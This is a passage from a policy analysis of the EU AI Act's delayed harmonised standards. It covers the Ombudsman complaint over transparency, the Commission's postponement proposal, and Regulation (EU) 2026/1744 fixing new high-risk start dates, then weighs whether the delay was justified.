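Confidentiality also made it hard for companies to prepare. To help fill the gap in public information, *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) describes the state of the drafts and reports on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including the AI company Mistral and the defence company Helsing. It calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act and looks especially at how start-ups and smaller companies are dealing with them. The study came out in March 2025, seven months before the first enquiry draft, so these companies were planning around texts that could still change a great deal.

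Smith writes that people used to need access to committee meetings to get a clear picture of progress, or had to piece it together from minutes and draft work programmes. Some people put the number of standards as high as 40, which he says is far from reality. He built a public website that tracks each standard's status and target date.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained about the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It said the Commission was failing to ensure an open and accountable standard-setting process, and argued that large technology companies were overrepresented in JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

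The European Commission rejected most of this. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public has no overriding right to see drafts and minutes before then. It said releasing them would also harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It warned that applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

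The Commission addressed the balance of interests by citing a 2025 survey of the committee, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the members. Outsiders cannot easily check either side's claim, because the results are on a platform that requires a login and the platform's member list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

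The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was giving the standards a meaningful review before approving them. She still suggested several ways for the Commission to encourage more transparency. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made these suggestions public two days later.

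Greater openness would have let companies and legislators see much earlier which standards were in trouble. It might not have made the drafting faster, and more outside comments could have slowed it down. The Ombudsman's suggestions came six weeks after the citation of EN 18286 took effect, so they can influence only the remaining standards and later revisions.

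## How the high-risk rules were postponed

By April 2025 it was clear that most providers would not have standards in time to prepare for August 2026. The EU could keep the date and let companies comply without standards, give them substitutes to follow, or postpone the rules. The Commission first mentioned substitutes and then, in November 2025, proposed a postponement. Parliament and the Council accepted the postponement but changed how it worked.

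### Substitutes for the standards

In April 2025, Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* that the Commission "might consider temporary alternative solutions" to guide providers. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that the standards "are not mandatory" and that companies could develop high-risk systems without them, although using them would make compliance much easier. He did not say what the alternatives would be, but the Act offered two obvious candidates, guidelines and common specifications.

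Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They help a company that does not know what an article requires, but following them gives no presumption of conformity.

Common specifications give a presumption of conformity, so they are the only real legal substitute for a cited standard. Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can adopt them if the standards bodies miss the deadline in its request and it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. They are less voluntary than standards, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

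CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline, which met the first of these conditions. Whether the second was met was more doubtful, since they were promising standards for 2026. The Commission would also have had to write technical rules on the subjects that JTC 21 was struggling with, and would probably have faced the same shortage of experts. It had adopted no common specifications by November 2025, and its proposal that month listed them among the items that were late.

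### Calls for a pause

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose AI models. Regnier answered that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote the EU's 2024 report on competitiveness, called for a halt to the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood, an argument that did not depend on the standards being late.

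The Commission seems to have decided late to postpone the high-risk rules. Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported on 10 November that the draft reform package contained no "stop-the-clock" for the AI Act, but the version the Commission published nine days later included one.

### The November 2025 proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) did not simply name a later date. It tied the start of the rules to the support available to companies:

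1. The Commission would assess whether enough support for compliance was available. This could include harmonised standards, common specifications and its own guidelines.
2. It would confirm this in a formal decision.
3. The rules would start six months after the decision for Annex III systems, and twelve months after it for Annex I systems.
4. If no decision came in time, the rules would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

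A decision on 1 March 2027, for example, would have started the Annex III rules on 1 September 2027 and the Annex I rules on 1 March 2028. The decision had to come before 2 June 2027 to affect Annex III systems, because otherwise the rules for those systems would have started on the latest permitted date.

The proposal left the Commission a lot of discretion because it did not specify which standards had to be ready, or whether guidelines alone would be enough. The Commission was preparing about a dozen sets of guidelines at the time, so it could perhaps have made the rules apply while several standards were still missing.

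### Why the dates became fixed

Parliament and the Council removed the Commission's decision and made the two latest dates the actual start dates. The final law does not directly explain this choice. Under recital 40, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the law's reasons, the Commission should have support ready in due time "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". These two concerns probably explain the fixed dates as well.

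Fixed dates are easier to plan around. Under the proposal, a company selling a hiring tool would have known the latest date the rules could start but not the actual date, and might have had only six months' notice. However, the support would already have been available during those six months. With a fixed date, the Commission could cite a standard only a few weeks before the rules start, or after. The proposal did not fully guarantee support either, because its latest dates would have applied even without any standards.

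The proposal also gave some of the experts drafting the standards an incentive to work slowly. They work for companies that the rules will cover, and each month of delay in the standards could have delayed the rules by a month, up to the latest dates allowed. With fixed dates, slow drafting only leaves those companies less time to prepare. This is probably a better incentive, but it may not be strong. The original date was also fixed, and the standards were still late. Some companies may now expect the EU to move the date again.

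Removing the decision also ruled out an earlier start, though this probably made little difference. If JTC 21 had finished all the standards by the end of 2026 and the Commission had taken three months to cite them, as it did with EN 18286, the decision could have come in March 2027. The Annex III rules would then have started in September, about three months before the fixed date. Even that was unlikely unless the Commission had relied on guidelines, because the standards on data quality and bias were so far behind.

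### Regulation (EU) 2026/1744

The final law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), postponed the start of the high-risk rules by sixteen months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for Annex I systems, to 2 August 2028.

The negotiators were working against the original deadline. If the amendment had not been in force by 2 August 2026, the Annex III rules would have started to apply. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, the last negotiating session was planned for 28 April. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records an agreement on 6 May, which member states' representatives confirmed a week later. The formal steps followed quickly:

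- 16 June 2026: Parliament approved the text.
- 29 June: the Council approved it.
- 8 July: the presidents of both institutions signed it.
- 24 July: it appeared in the Official Journal.
- 27 July: it entered into force, six days before the old date.

(The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, dates the adoption to 29 May. The law's own footnotes give the June dates.)

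Recitals 2 and 40 give late standards as one of several reasons for the postponement, without ranking them. Recital 2 says compliance was more burdensome than expected because of the "delayed preparation of standards" and delays in setting up national supervision and conformity assessment. Recital 40, which introduces the new dates, lists delays to standards, common specifications, guidance and national authorities, and says they put the rules' effective start at risk and could raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified.

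In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act's negotiation in the European Parliament, says she thinks the debate blames the standards too much. The Act can legally apply without standards, but it needs national authorities to enforce it, and many member states had not finished setting them up. She therefore considers the member states' delays "an even more substantial factor". That seems right legally, but the missing standards were probably the bigger problem for a company deciding what to test and document.

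### Time to prepare with EN 18286

EN 18286, the quality management standard, is so far the only one for which preparation time can be calculated. According to Digital Policy Alert, it takes legal effect on 14 October 2026.

| Systems | Original start | Time from citation to original start | New start | Time from citation to new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | 2 August 2026 | None: citation came 73 days after it | 2 December 2027 | 414 days |
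| Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 292 days | 2 August 2028 | 658 days |

Companies could start a little earlier than this, because CEN-CENELEC had announced that it would publish the standard by 30 July 2026. That was three days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems, and 490 days before the new date. Without the postponement, providers of these systems would have had almost no time to work with even the finished text.

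The 414 days apply only to the quality management standard. The European Parliament timeline lists all the other requested standards as still under development in October 2026. If JTC 21 finishes one of them at the end of December 2026 and the Commission again takes about three months to cite it, providers will have roughly eight months to use it before the Annex III rules start. If citation instead came 1.2 years after publication, the 2024 average, the standard would gain legal effect around March 2028, after the rules have started.

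Some of the guidance is also due late. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with existing product laws, and until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III date, to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale.

### Was the postponement justified?

The Commission argued mainly that applying the rules without standards, guidance or assessment bodies would significantly raise compliance costs, and said it would also slow innovation. Banks, which use high-risk AI for credit scoring, were among those that welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

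There is little evidence on cost. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million, but the postponement was only one of its many measures. The Commission did no impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Parliament and the Council then chose between two ways of postponing the rules, so there were at least two options to compare. The Jacques Delors Centre criticises the wider digital package for making substantive changes without properly assessing them, and calls the savings calculation "overly simplistic" and one-sided.

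Opponents of the postponement can answer the cost argument by citing the Commission's April 2025 statement that the standards are not mandatory. A company selling a CV-screening tool could still have complied without them, though at greater expense and with less certainty. This answer is weaker for biometric systems, because without standards their providers would have needed a notified body, and member states were late in designating such bodies. Some of these systems might have been impossible to sell legally in August 2026, whatever their makers spent. This is perhaps the best argument for a postponement, but it would have justified a much narrower one than was adopted.

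The main argument against the delay is that people must wait longer for protection. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. He was objecting to the whole package, including its changes on the use of personal data, so the delay accounts for only part of the harm he describes.

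The Commission replied that the proposal changed neither which systems the Act covers nor what they must do, and so should not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights. But the critics object to the timing, which this reply does not address. A better reply is that other protections still apply in the meantime. Lenders and employers are still bound by discrimination law, and the Act's transparency rules for chatbots took effect in August 2026 as planned. The law that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026. However, none of these protections requires a company to test a hiring tool for bias before selling it, as the postponed rules would.

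The postponement will affect some products for much longer than sixteen months. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly, and the cutoff for this exemption has moved to the new dates. If a company sells the first copy of a CV-screening tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Frequent updates will probably end the exemption for many software products, but the exemption still gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major redesigns afterwards.

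The postponement also benefits companies that waited to prepare. Companies could not rely on it until the summer of 2026, so the careful ones had already paid for much of their preparation, while competitors that had done nothing gained sixteen months. The usual defence is that providers as a group did not cause the delay and should not be penalised for it. This is fair for most providers, but less convincing for large companies with experts on JTC 21, if Corporate Europe Observatory is right that they are overrepresented there.

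Other critics think the Act itself is too burdensome. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the real problems are in the Act's design and that the reform gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain". A provider that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in December 2027. Even a finished standard may not help much, in her view, because one that has to cover healthcare, policing and education can be workable in one field and almost meaningless in another. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026), Stan found a similar split over the EU's wider deregulation drive. Industry called it too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far.

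Besides moving dates, the reform extends the Act's simplified form for technical documentation from small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones, and lets assessment bodies apply once for approval under several laws. It also removes machinery from the Act's direct requirements, and equivalent requirements will follow in machinery law. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people well enough that the Act's own requirements can be limited. Raposo accepts that the changes to conformity assessment could simplify it considerably on paper, but doubts that there will be enough qualified assessment bodies to make them work.

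As one remedy for this burden, the reform requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", additional standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together. These are to build on the AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited, so the standards bodies will have difficulty finishing them until the current set is complete.
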